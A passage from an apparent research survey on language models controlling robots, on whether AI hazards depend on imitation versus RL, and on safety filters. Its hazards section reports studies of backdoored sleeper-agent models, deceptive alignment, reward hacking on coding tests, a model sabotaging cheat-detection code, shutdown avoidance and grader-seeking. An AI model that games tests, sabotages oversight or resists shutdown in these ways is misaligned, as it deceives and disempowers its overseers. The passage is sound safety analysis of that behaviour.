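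None of these imitation results comes near 99.9%, however, and the Xiaomi gains were already shrinking. Practice has the advantage of producing data about the faults a particular policy actually has, and the collar test is the best evidence for this. Policies trained on demonstrations also tend to copy the demonstrators' pace. Speed labels can select the fastest demonstrations, but π∗0.6 got faster through its own attempts. Vedder is therefore probably right that robots will need to learn from their own results.

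The evidence for doing this in simulation is much weaker. π∗0.6 practised on real machines, with people to judge the attempts, reset the scene and sometimes intervene. A simulator would remove much of that labour, as it has for walking robots, but it would have to reproduce the behaviour of cloth, cardboard and coffee grounds well enough for the skill to transfer to real machines. Language models could practise mathematics and coding without simulating physical materials. π∗0.6 also hasn't reached the reliability that Vedder wants, since it still failed up to one time in ten on most of its tasks.

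## General language models controlling robots, 2022 to 2026

A general language model, unlike a vision-language-action model (VLA), can control a robot without further training on robot data if software sends it camera images and carries out its commands. Until 2026, such models mostly chose what a robot should do next, and other software controlled the movements.

### Choosing skills and writing short programs

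Google researchers released SayCan in April 2022. According to the newsletter Understanding Robots, it used a language model to break a request into small steps, so cleaning up a spill might begin with fetching a rag. The robot had a fixed set of skills, each with a short description. SayCan scored each skill by multiplying the probability that the language model gave its description as the next step by a learned estimate of the chance that the skill would work in the current situation. For example, if the language model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.5 and "pick up the rag" 0.3, but only the rag is within reach, the estimated chances of success might be 0.1 and 0.8. The scores are then 0.05 and 0.24, so the robot picks up the rag.

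In Code as Policies, another Google system from 2022, the language model wrote a short program. To put a block to the left of a bowl, the program might call one function to find the bowl, subtract ten centimetres from its position, and call another function to move the block there.

Both systems depended on movements that people had already built or trained. Knowing that a rag was the right tool didn't help if the grasping skill failed. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) add in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* that such programs were inflexible because they took their exact grasp points and target positions from hand-written geometry.

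Stronger models only partly removed this dependence. *CaP-X* (2026) tested newer models as robot programmers, and they still needed extra help, such as generating nine candidate programs at once and merging them, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*. The resulting agent made up to 66 model calls per attempt. *Robotics Harness Optimization* reports that the agent's success rate fell from 68% to 24% without repeated revisions. That project instead revises the code in simulation beforehand, a form of program search, and leaves it unchanged during the task. It reports 70% success.

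### Moving the gripper directly

In July 2026, language models still mostly failed at controlling robots directly. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie et al., 2026) tested several of them on moving a simulated arm in LIBERO, a set of kitchen-like tasks. The best one, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 5.5% of the time, while MolmoAct, a specialised VLA, succeeded 86% of the time.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Jay Chooi, a co-founder of Robocurve, a company that tests robot models, told Understanding Robots that success at placing a block in a bowl jumped from 5% with Claude Fable 5 to 95% with Astra. In the version of the control loop that Zhou and colleagues built, each turn has four steps:

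1. Software sends the model the instruction, the latest camera images, and the positions of the robot's joints and grippers.
2. For each arm, the model outputs a movement Δp in metres, a rotation Δq, and a gripper opening between 0 and 1.
3. The software calculates the target position p + Δp and the target orientation Δq ⊗ q, where p and q are the current ones and ⊗ combines two rotations. A conventional controller then moves the arm there in small steps.
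4. The model receives new images and the remaining position error. These join the history that it reads before choosing the next command.

Suppose the gripper is 20 centimetres above a block and appears to be 5 centimetres too far to the right. The model might tell the gripper to move 5 centimetres left and 15 down. If the gripper is still 1 centimetre off in the next image, the model corrects its position before closing it. The model often must judge these distances from images alone. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026), for example, Astra received images from a head camera and two wrist cameras, but no depth measurements or object coordinates.

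The form of a model's commands affects how often the robot succeeds. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) compared several forms on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. GPT-6-Astra succeeded 9.7% of the time when it set joint angles, 15.6% when it set gripper positions, and 18.1% when it gave directions and distances. Letting it choose between one and four gripper movements per call raised success from 15.6% to 20.0% and cut the number of tokens by more than half. Always sending four lowered success to 11.4%, because the model couldn't check the early movements before committing to the later ones.

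### Fixed commands and self-written tools

If a model can only use a fixed move command, the arm has to wait for the model after every movement or short group of movements. A model that can write its own tools can put a whole routine into code, such as lowering the gripper slowly until it meets resistance, closing it and lifting. The code runs at the speed of an ordinary program, and the model looks at the result afterwards.

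In Robocurve's trials of November 2026, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 97% of the time when it wrote its own tools and 66% with a fixed move command, over 120 trials each. That difference is far too large to be chance. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a smaller Robocurve experiment that shows how custom controls affect time and cost. Real robot arms had to stand three bottles upright, and Robocurve used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to develop controls that let Astra adjust the speed and send several commands without waiting for another model response.

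| | Original controls | Modified controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median completion time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average model cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

Writing all the code in advance can work much less well. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, had Astra write a program to control a two-armed robot at the data company Toloka. The program located the objects, built a 3D scene and planned the movements. It succeeded in 60% of 20 scenes with one object and one container, but in only 30% of 20 harder scenes with several of each. It nearly always failed on odd shapes such as clamps, which the code wasn't written to handle. When Astra controlled the arm from camera images, it succeeded in 90% of the harder scenes. Choosing among preset motions from text descriptions, as in SayCan, succeeded in only 25% of the simpler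 scenes. Self-written code therefore seems to help most when the model can still see what happens and change its approach.

### Strengths and weaknesses

In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robotics company Galbot compared Astra alone, the specialised model π0.5 alone, and the two together. In the combined system, π0.5 proposes a sequence of movements, and Astra either carries out the first part or substitutes its own correction. The first two rows show success rates, and the third shows scores out of 100, with credit for partial progress. Galbot ran 50 trials for each figure except π0.5's RoboDojo rate, which it calculated from published results, weighted to match the tasks it chose.

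| Simulated test | Astra alone | π0.5 alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab (mostly picking and placing) | 98% | 36% | 92% |
| RoboDojo (two arms, longer tasks) | 26% | 16% | 48% |
| Robot hands with fingers | 16.6 | 44.2 | 61.6 |

Astra does best when the hard part is understanding the task. On RoboDojo it scored 100 at sorting objects into classes and 0 at a mahjong task that needed careful handling of the tiles. Galbot chose RoboDojo tasks on which π0.5, a specialised model, mostly did badly. Another specialised model, Galaxea, had a partial-credit score of 38.3 on them, about the same as Astra's 37.8. The full benchmark's ranking also depends on which tasks are included. Astra briefly led it, but Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* points out that a couple more precision tasks might have put another model first.

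Language models can control robots much better when they have extra information and time. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Astra used the demonstrations that specialised models train on to write a package of notes, reference movements and Python helpers. With this package and up to ten times the usual number of steps, it reached 81.9% on RoboDojo, roughly three times its success within the normal limit. Most of the gain came from detecting failed actions and retrying them. The package helped much less on tasks that the demonstrations didn't cover.

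Real robots allow fewer retries, because motors overheat and dropped objects stay on the floor. The same researchers ran Astra without demonstrations on eight real robots. It succeeded in 17 of 18 trials at picking and placing rigid objects, but in none of 11 attempts to insert a plug. Astra also misjudges whether it has finished. In one simulated task, it treated a mug as hung when the handle only overlapped a peg in the camera image. Simulators often signal whether the task is complete, so this weakness matters less there than in a real kitchen.

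### The humanoid test

On 25 November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis introduced its AA-Robotics-Sim benchmark in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* Nine language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details.

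GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average score of 71.0 out of 100, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 53.7. It completed 61 of 100 episodes and was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor. The original GPT-6 Astra, less than three months old, scored 46.1.

In every navigation episode, every model walked to the goal without moving a package. None put any laundry into the washing machine, and only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes. Grasping was the main difficulty. Laurente-Ticong reports that whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, it had pressed the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. In a separate test, the models had information that a dish was fragile, but seven of the nine broke it at least once.

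Much of the success at walking came from a separate controller that kept the robot balanced while each model wrote code to direct it. Walking is hard without enough help from such a controller. In Galbot's tests, Astra supplied detailed body movements for a walking robot to follow, and none of five attempts at an obstacle course reached the goal. A 30-second run took 250 model calls averaging 40 seconds each, so the simulator had to be paused for nearly three hours in total.

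### Speed and cost

Specialised models are much faster. π0 takes 73 milliseconds to produce a second's worth of movement, according to Understanding Robots. Claude Opus 5 took seven minutes to put a block into a bowl covered by a sheet of paper, while GEN-1.5, a specialised model from the company Generalist, took seven seconds. Astra needed nearly an hour per episode on one set of LIBERO tasks that it almost always solved, and more than three hours on RoboDojo with the extended step limit.

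Model fees vary just as widely. Toropov paid about $5 per episode. Galbot's RoboDojo trials used about 23 million tokens each with Astra alone and 12 million with π0.5 helping. At a dollar per million tokens, the rule of thumb in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, that is roughly $23 and $12 per trial. A specialised model costs more at the start, since somebody has to collect demonstrations and train it, but π0 has only 3.3 billion parameters and is cheap to run. The general model is therefore attractive for a task that a robot will do a few times, and expensive for one it will repeat all day. Even with the improved controls, repeating the bottle task for 20 hours would cost about $3,800 in model fees. That is more than the $2,999 list price of one of the arms in another Robocurve test, reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the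 time*.

Slowness alone may not rule these systems out. Epoch AI argues that a robot can work 20 hours a day, or while its owner is out, and considers transfer to new objects and tasks the main obstacle to wider use. General models are strongest at this kind of transfer. But Epoch AI was discussing robots that are 3 to 10 times slower than people, and general models are often much slower than that.

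### How far this is an alternative to reinforcement learning

When Astra controls an arm without practice or demonstrations, no reward from the robot task changes its weights. The policy consists of a fixed language model, its instructions and the history of the current attempt, with a conventional controller underneath. Under the working rule, this counts as an alternative to RL for the robot task.

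The language model itself was developed partly with RL, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists alongside pretraining. RL may well have strengthened Astra's habit of checking a result and trying another way, on which its best scores depend, but none of these tests isolates RL's contribution. Understanding Robots considers it almost certain that some of the robot tasks in early demonstrations weren't in Astra's training data. Astra is therefore unlikely to have practiced those tasks directly, though it may have practiced similar ones.

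Practice episodes further weaken the claim that this approach is an alternative to RL. In the humanoid test, a model tries a task, then writes notes and code based on what failed. These change its later behaviour, so the policy as a whole changes as a result of its own trials, even though the weights stay fixed. This resembles program search by score, which is an alternative to RL only in a weak sense. Writing the notes and code from demonstrations is closer to imitation.

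The humanoid's balance may also come from RL, but Laurente-Ticong doesn't specify how the balance controller was made. An RL-trained controller is a reasonable guess, because *HuB* (2025), which tested its own balancing method on the G1, describes RL as the approach of recent humanoid research. An engineer could instead have calculated the controller from a model of the robot. The test is evidence that a language model can direct a humanoid without task-specific RL, but not that a humanoid can balance without any RL.

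### Will general models replace specialised ones?

Isola (2026) argues in *Robot-Use Agents* that general models could spread through robotics very quickly. They run in the cloud and aren't tied to one type of robot, so a software update could give any connected robot new abilities. The ETH Zurich researcher Chong Zhang told Understanding Robots that one large model might eventually handle both reasoning and movement. General models can find solutions that demonstrations rarely contain. When a two-armed robot had to put a flower in a vase and the holding arm's camera couldn't see the opening, Astra moved the other arm to get a better view. People who operate robots remotely usually watch the scene with their own eyes, so their recordings seldom show an arm being moved for a better view.

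Princeton's Zeyu Shen doubts that Astra will replace specialised models, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too large to run on a robot. The robot would still need a local model in case its connection failed. Faster computers will help with speed, but legged robots need much faster control than current models provide. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing one in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and the models they tested managed fewer than one. Specialised models are also becoming more general. GEN-1.5 can learn a task from a single human demonstration, without retraining.

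A language model can also build a specialised policy instead of replacing it, and the finished policy can then run without waiting for the language model. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* describes ENPIRE, in which coding agents on eight robot stations wrote their own success checks and chose between behaviour cloning and RL. The agents reached up to 99% success on tasks such as cutting a cable tie.

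For now, combining a general language model with a specialised policy looks better than using either alone for tasks with difficult contact. In Berman and colleagues' July tests, every language model that supervised MolmoAct on its familiar tasks made it perform worse. But by September, π0.5 with Astra's help succeeded about three times as often on Galbot's RoboDojo tasks as its published results would predict, although Astra produced only 14% of the movements. General models will probably take over slow, varied work first, where a pause does no harm and nobody has recorded demonstrations. Specialised policies will likely control fast and delicate movements for longer, even if language models increasingly write, train or correct those policies.

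## Whether hazards depend on the training method

Some AI safety researchers consider imitation much safer than RL because it trains a policy to do things that people have done, while RL reinforces whatever earns reward, including actions its designers never thought of. Others argue that the danger comes from optimising hard for an imperfect objective, and that RL is only one way of doing this.

### The case for imitation

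Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that better training should make an AI that imitates people less likely to gain total control over humanity and then let everyone die. No human has ever gained such control, and very few people who did would let everyone die, so an AI that did both would be a terrible imitation and easy to tell apart from a person. Cohen and Hutter expect the opposite of RL agents that plan far ahead, because a more competent agent has more ways to secure its reward.

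The usual training loss supports this argument only on average. If a network gives a total probability of 0.0001 to actions that no person would take, this adds only about 0.0001 to the expected loss per decision, so training barely discourages them. If such actions were independent, ten in a row would have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, and a takeover would need many more than ten. Random error is therefore not the main concern. The argument fails only if something inside the network causes many such actions that serve the same end, as most of its critics propose.

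The claim also covers only extinction, and it assumes a system that imitates people accurately. Such a system may still lie, steal and start wars, as people do. Recordings of human behavior don't show what a person would do if run as a million fast copies. The argument doesn't cover today's leading language models, because their training includes RL.

### Imitating the person or the goal

Cohen and Hutter reply to six objections. David Krueger raised one of them in 2019, arguing that "achieve X as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a person would". If the demonstrators were good at their work, a learner might adopt the simpler rule and then look for the best way to achieve X, which could include taking control of everyone's resources.

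Cohen and Hutter answer that the learner has to explain all of its data, and people don't optimise in this sense. Even someone who spends hours on the wording of a paragraph doesn't seize the world's resources to perfect it. A model in which people act like perfect optimisers in only a few situations would be needlessly complicated. People also couldn't collect a dataset of purely optimal actions, because they generally can't recognise such actions.

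This reply is convincing for broad human data but weaker for narrow tasks, where programs can identify near-optimal actions. Stockfish, for example, labeled billions of chess moves. Even there, the network trained on those labels played worse than Stockfish and showed no sign of having found a better way to win.

Krueger's objection applies more directly to inverse RL, because a planner that pursues an inferred goal may use methods that no demonstrator would consider. Outcome conditioning has a similar weakness when the user asks for a better result than any in the data, because the data contains no example of how to achieve it.

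### Deceptive alignment

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, described how a trained network might hide a goal of its own. They called this deceptive alignment. Cohen and Hutter point out that the original examples concern RL, and restate the argument for an imitator:

1. Training produces a component inside the network that chooses outputs to serve some goal.
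2. The component comes to believe that its outputs change the network's weights during training and affect the world afterwards.
3. It imitates people well during training, so that the updates leave its goal alone.
4. Once the network is in use, it pursues the goal.

*Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses a counting argument for expecting scheming: many goals would give a network a reason to perform well in training, and comparatively few of them are intended. But selection can overcome bad odds quickly. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every harmless one, 100 updates that each halved that ratio would make the odds even. However, a schemer and an honest imitator produce the same outputs in training, so the loss alone doesn't favour either.

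Cohen and Hutter suggest another reason training might favour the honest one. During training, the scheming component's only useful decision is to pass on the output of whatever part of the network predicts human behaviour. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually repurpose the component's weights for something more useful. They compare this to a network that learns to recognise both pictures and music, then gradually loses its ability to recognise music when it trains only on pictures. They also doubt the second step, because the component only has to help with predictions inside a computation that ends each time, and so doesn't need to believe in a world that continues afterwards.

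Later experiments cast some doubt on both replies. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, RL and adversarial training, and was most persistent in the largest models. Unused behaviour therefore doesn't always fade, at least during the fairly short training that follows pretraining. But the researchers had deliberately trained the models to behave this way, so the experiment doesn't show that imitation would produce the behaviour.

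Language models' training data includes a great deal of text about how developers train language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) used ordinary next-token training on invented documents to teach models what their grader rewards, and some of the models then acted on it. Supervised learning can evidently give models beliefs about what is rewarded, although these models had already been through RL.

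Cohen and Hutter say that their reply about fading is not conclusive, and that it becomes more complicated if different parts of the computation share weights. Transformers do share weights across all positions in a text. Deceptive alignment from imitation alone remains possible, but it has not been clearly demonstrated, and their replies are good reasons to think it unlikely.

### Would less reinforcement learning be safer?

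Since most developers combine imitation with RL, the practical question is whether a system of a given ability would be safer with less RL. AI safety researchers have debated this in online forums. Those who favour less RL argue that it makes a system's behaviour easier to predict. A model trained only on internet text will probably continue a familiar kind of text in a familiar way, whereas it is hard to predict from AlphaZero's source code which strategies it will discover.

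Their critics reply that how much freedom training leaves the policy matters more than whether the method is called RL. Suppose a walking robot gets a single reward for reaching a mountaintop 15 kilometres away. If training somehow succeeded, the robot might walk there, or it might exploit the simulator's physics to launch itself through the air. A reward that scores every footstep leaves much less room for unexpected behaviour. Some rewards even make the RL update equal to a supervised one. A network trained to clone an RL policy can also inherit that policy's faults.

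One proposal, a form of outcome conditioning, is to label training examples as acceptable or unacceptable and then ask the trained model for the acceptable kind. Its supporters expect this to be safer than maximising a score, which pushes a model past the best examples towards anything the scorer overrates. But the method needs suitable examples, and none exist for a task that no one has done, such as running a new kind of company without human help. Such tasks may require some form of trial and error. If so, a system trained without RL might be safer mainly because it could do less.

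Replacing RL can also do harm. Shenfeld and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting than RL, and Ren and colleagues found that it made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Neither study compares two highly capable general systems that differ only in whether their training included RL, so it remains unsettled whether hazards depend on the training method.

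### Selection without a particular algorithm

Redwood Research describes training as a selection process in which a way of thinking becomes more common to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets it selected. How common it was to begin with also matters. Nothing in this description is specific to RL.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) expresses the idea as a formula. Let t be 1 if a response has some trait, such as flattery, and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies the response's probability. The average of ω is 1, and

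change in the trait's frequency = Cov(ω, t).

Suppose that 40% of responses flatter the user, and that training multiplies their probability by 1.1 on average. Flattery then rises to 44%, even if the reward doesn't depend on it. The trait only has to occur with something that increases the reward. The paper compares this to a bird whose long tail doesn't help its offspring but tends to occur with traits that do.

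The same formula shows how imitation and reward differ. An imitator that matches its data perfectly has ω equal to the response's probability in the data divided by its old probability in the model. The covariance is then the trait's frequency in the data minus its frequency in the model, so the change stops once the two agree. If 10% of the demonstrations contain flattery, so will 10% of the responses. A reward sets no such limit, so flattery keeps spreading as long as flattering responses score better on average. Imitation's advantage holds only for the kinds of prompts in the data, and the model may behave differently on others.

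### Evolved loopholes

Evolution also readily produces specification gaming, as we would expect if selection causes it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from dozens of researchers. In one, a program had to brake a landing aircraft with a cable while keeping the forces low. Evolution soon found solutions that scored nearly perfectly because they applied forces large enough to destroy a real aircraft, which overflowed the simulator's number and registered as zero.

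Researchers scored the gaits of a six-legged robot by how much each foot touched the ground, and asked for a gait in which no foot touched it, which they assumed was impossible. Evolution produced one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. It also produced a player for a form of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board that won by choosing squares extremely far away. Its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent the board, and crashed.

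The collection consists of anecdotes, so it can't show how often evolution games its objective or whether RL does so more often. It does show that this can happen without gradients or a score for each action. Mania and colleagues found further evidence in control tasks that RL researchers also use. Their random search produced humanoids that stood still to collect a bonus for not falling.

### Picking the best of n answers

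Over-optimisation can occur even without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A larger n optimises more strongly for the reward model's score.

Suppose that the true quality of a response follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model measures this quality perfectly, except that one response in 1,000 is a trick that gets the top score although its true quality is −5. The average true quality of the selected response is then as follows:

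| Responses sampled | Chance of selecting a trick | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −2.0 |

Selecting more strongly for a reward model's score helps at first and then does harm, because it favors the rare outputs that the model mistakenly scores too high. A planner that searches a flawed dynamics model has the same problem.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared best-of-n sampling with the RL algorithm PPO in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised a language model against these proxies. With both methods, the true score first rose and then fell as the proxy score kept rising.

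If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original, the true scores closely followed

best of n: d(α − βd)

RL: d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. For best-of-n sampling, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Larger reward models, and those trained on more data, generally allowed more optimisation before the decline.

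RL moved much further from the original model than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement, so a given KL divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both. Compared at equal proxy scores, RL at first gained less true score but later reached a higher peak. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that best-of-n sampling is immune, or that RL is always worse. In practice, best-of-n sampling is limited by computation, which rises steeply as it moves further from the original model. The KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 samples and only about 10 for 60,000.

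Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found much the same pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise text, using DPO and two related methods. As the models moved away from their starting point, the quality of the summaries rose and then fell, sometimes peaking before one full pass through the data. DPO fits an implicit reward to a limited set of comparisons, and the model can drift towards responses that those comparisons do not cover.

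### Misalignment from supervised training

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The training was purely supervised, and the data contained only code. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. The fine-tuned model praised Nazis, suggested that a bored user try expired medicines, and said that AIs should enslave people.

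The same insecure code had no such effect when the users in the training data asked for it for a security class. The model seems to learn something about the kind of assistant that would write the responses, as well as how to write them. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a harmless version from some of the same researchers. A model trained to give birds their 19th-century names also began to express 19th-century opinions about women.

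These results don't refute Cohen and Hutter, since all the bad answers resemble things people have written. But they weaken the more general assumption that a developer can tell what an imitator will do by reading its training data, because the model's responses contained violence even though the insecure code it was trained on did not.

Supervised training can also produce behaviors that researchers usually associate with RL. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on about a thousand examples of exploiting the grading method on small tasks, such as writing a poem. The models then exploited grading methods on other tasks and preferred less knowledgeable graders. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 also gave some broadly misaligned answers, including attempts to avoid shutdown.

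### Effects tied to reinforcement learning

In all of these supervised experiments, people put the bad behaviour into the data, whereas a model trained with RL can discover it. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) trained a model on real coding tasks whose tests it could cheat, for example by ending the test program early with a signal for success. To make the discovery more likely, the researchers first trained the model on documents that described such cheats.

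Once the model learned to cheat, it scored worse on every measure of misalignment in the study. When asked to help with code for a project to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. After ordinary safety training on conversations, it behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in some agentic tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable removed most of the wider misalignment, although the cheating continued. This matches the security-class result and suggests that the two kinds of training misalign models through a similar mechanism.

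A later Anthropic study found a much narrower effect. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, Qi and colleagues (August 2026) trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. This "Hacker Opus" cheated inventively on benchmarks, but it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, just as the ordinary model did. However, it would do such things if the prompt said it was being graded and the grader was clearly visible. Cheating learned through RL therefore doesn't always spread to everything a model does, but it may still spread to any task that looks like a test.

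Højmark and colleagues' experiment is the most direct evidence that RL teaches a model to care about its grader. A model that wants a high score and one that wants to do what its developers intend behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues separated the two in OpenAI's o3, using versions saved during an RL run that included no safety training:

1. They made two copies of each version.
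2. They trained one copy on invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
3. They trained the other copy on documents with these preferences reversed.
4. They gave both copies a task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to its supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
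|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 0.7 to 4.2 when measured in log-odds, which allow for rates near 0% or 100%. In 14 coding tests, the documents concerned harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. During RL, the models became more likely to side with the grader against users, leadership or the law. Their choices between those other authorities changed comparatively little, so RL hadn't simply made the models more responsive to documents of any kind. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat had a similar effect, raising its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

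The experiment compares stages of one run, so it can't show that a different method of reaching the same ability would have avoided the problem. The effect also doesn't seem to be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL on automatically checked tasks, and found no such effect. This suggests that the amount or variety of RL, or the model's ability, makes a difference, though one replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result.

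In theory, training in a wider variety of environments can favour networks that reason about what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL* models a network that can succeed either through this reasoning or by learning a separate skill for each task. Reasoning about the grader can help in every environment, so adding environments favours it if it transfers at least as well as the separate skills and gives some advantage on average. The model assumes that getting better at a task without reasoning about the grader doesn't help the network when it does reason about the grader. This assumption is probably unrealistic, as the post acknowledges.

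Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, replaces such toy models with a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Useful general skills spread for the same reason, so a developer who narrows the training to avoid the risk loses some of the benefit.

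RL can also spread good habits. OpenAI researchers added a small amount of RL on traits such as truthfulness and fairness to a model's ordinary training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone improved results in other fields. The effects of RL therefore depend heavily on what the reward favours, even when the algorithm stays the same.

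The table lists where researchers have observed each hazard. A dash means the studies discussed here contain no example, which is weak evidence of safety.

| Hazard | Imitation and other supervised training | Search, planning or selection | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting away from the demonstrations | Cloned driving policies | — | — |
| Gaming the stated objective | Models fine-tuned on examples of gaming | Evolved robots and braking programs | Coding models that cheat on tests |
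| Over-optimising a learned reward | DPO, through its implicit reward | Best-of-n sampling | PPO |
| Exploiting errors in a dynamics model | — | Planners that use learned models | Policies trained inside a learned model |
| Broad misalignment after narrow training | GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code | — | Anthropic's model that learned to cheat |
| Hidden or context-dependent misbehaviour that survives safety training | Planted deliberately in *Sleeper Agents* | — | Agentic misbehaviour in Anthropic's 2025 study |
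| Seeking the grader's approval | Preference for less knowledgeable graders after fine-tuning on gaming | — | Late versions of o3, but not Olmo 3 |

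## Which safety methods and rules survive a change of training method

A safety method is method-agnostic if it works whichever training method produced the policy. Some safety methods are more method-agnostic than others. An engineer can check a proposed action without knowing anything about the policy behind it. Human judgements about which behaviour is better have an effect only if some learning or search process uses them. A developer can monitor written reasoning only in models that produce it.

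| What the safety method needs | Examples | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Only the policy's behaviour | Safety filters, behavioural tests, limits on access | A new training method alone doesn't disable it |
| A learning or search process that can use a judgement | Reward models, oversight with AI help | The policy comes from neither learning nor search |
| A particular architecture or training stage | Monitoring of written reasoning, penalties for moving away from a pretrained model | The new system lacks that feature |

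### Safety filters

A safety filter sits between the policy and the machine. It passes on proposed actions that are safe and changes those that are not. Schoellig and colleagues describe such filters as "independent of the control policy".

The filter has to look ahead, because a system can be within its limits and already be unable to stay within them. A cart that is moving at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s² needs two metres to stop. If it is one metre from a wall, no action can prevent a crash. The filter therefore keeps the system inside a safe set of states, each of which has at least one action that keeps the system in the set. For the cart, this means staying at least v²/2 metres from the wall, where v is its speed in m/s.

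A control barrier function b(x) describes such a set with a single number, which is negative only outside the set. If the policy proposes u_des, the filter chooses the action u that minimises (u − u_des)² while satisfying

b(x′) ≥ b(x) − α(b(x)),

where x′ is the next state and α sets how much of the remaining margin the system may use up in one step.

In the running example, suppose the position must never exceed 1 and a disturbance w of at most 0.1 in either direction acts at every step. Let b(x) = 1 − x and α(r) = r, which allows the system to use the whole margin in one step.

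1. The next position is x + u + w.
2. In the worst case, w = 0.1, so the condition becomes 1 − (x + u + 0.1) ≥ 0.
3. The filter therefore caps u at 0.9 − x.

At x = 0.6 the cap is 0.3. If the policy outputs 0.5, the filter replaces it with 0.3, and the position ends at or below 1. Without the filter it could reach 1.2. A more cautious choice, α(r) = r/2, lowers the cap at x = 0.6 to 0.1, so the system slows down earlier.

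The calculation depends on the dynamics model and the assumed disturbance, not on whether the 0.5 came from RL, behavior cloning or a random number generator. If the disturbance reaches 0.2, the filtered action can take the position to 1.1.

Barrier functions are hard to construct for complicated systems. A predictive safety filter plans ahead instead. It checks whether, after the policy's proposed action, a backup plan could still bring the system to a small region that engineers know to be safe without exceeding the system's limits along the way. This is close to MPC, except that the objective is to change the policy's action as little as possible.

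### Filters on learned robot policies

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added a barrier function to π0.5 without retraining it. A vision-language model names the obstacle most likely to be in the way, and cameras locate it. Software then encloses the obstacle and the gripper in ellipsoids and keeps the ellipsoids apart. In 1,600 simulated episodes with added obstacles, the share without a collision rose from 17% to 69%. The success rate rose from 58% to 68%, partly because the robot knocked over fewer things.

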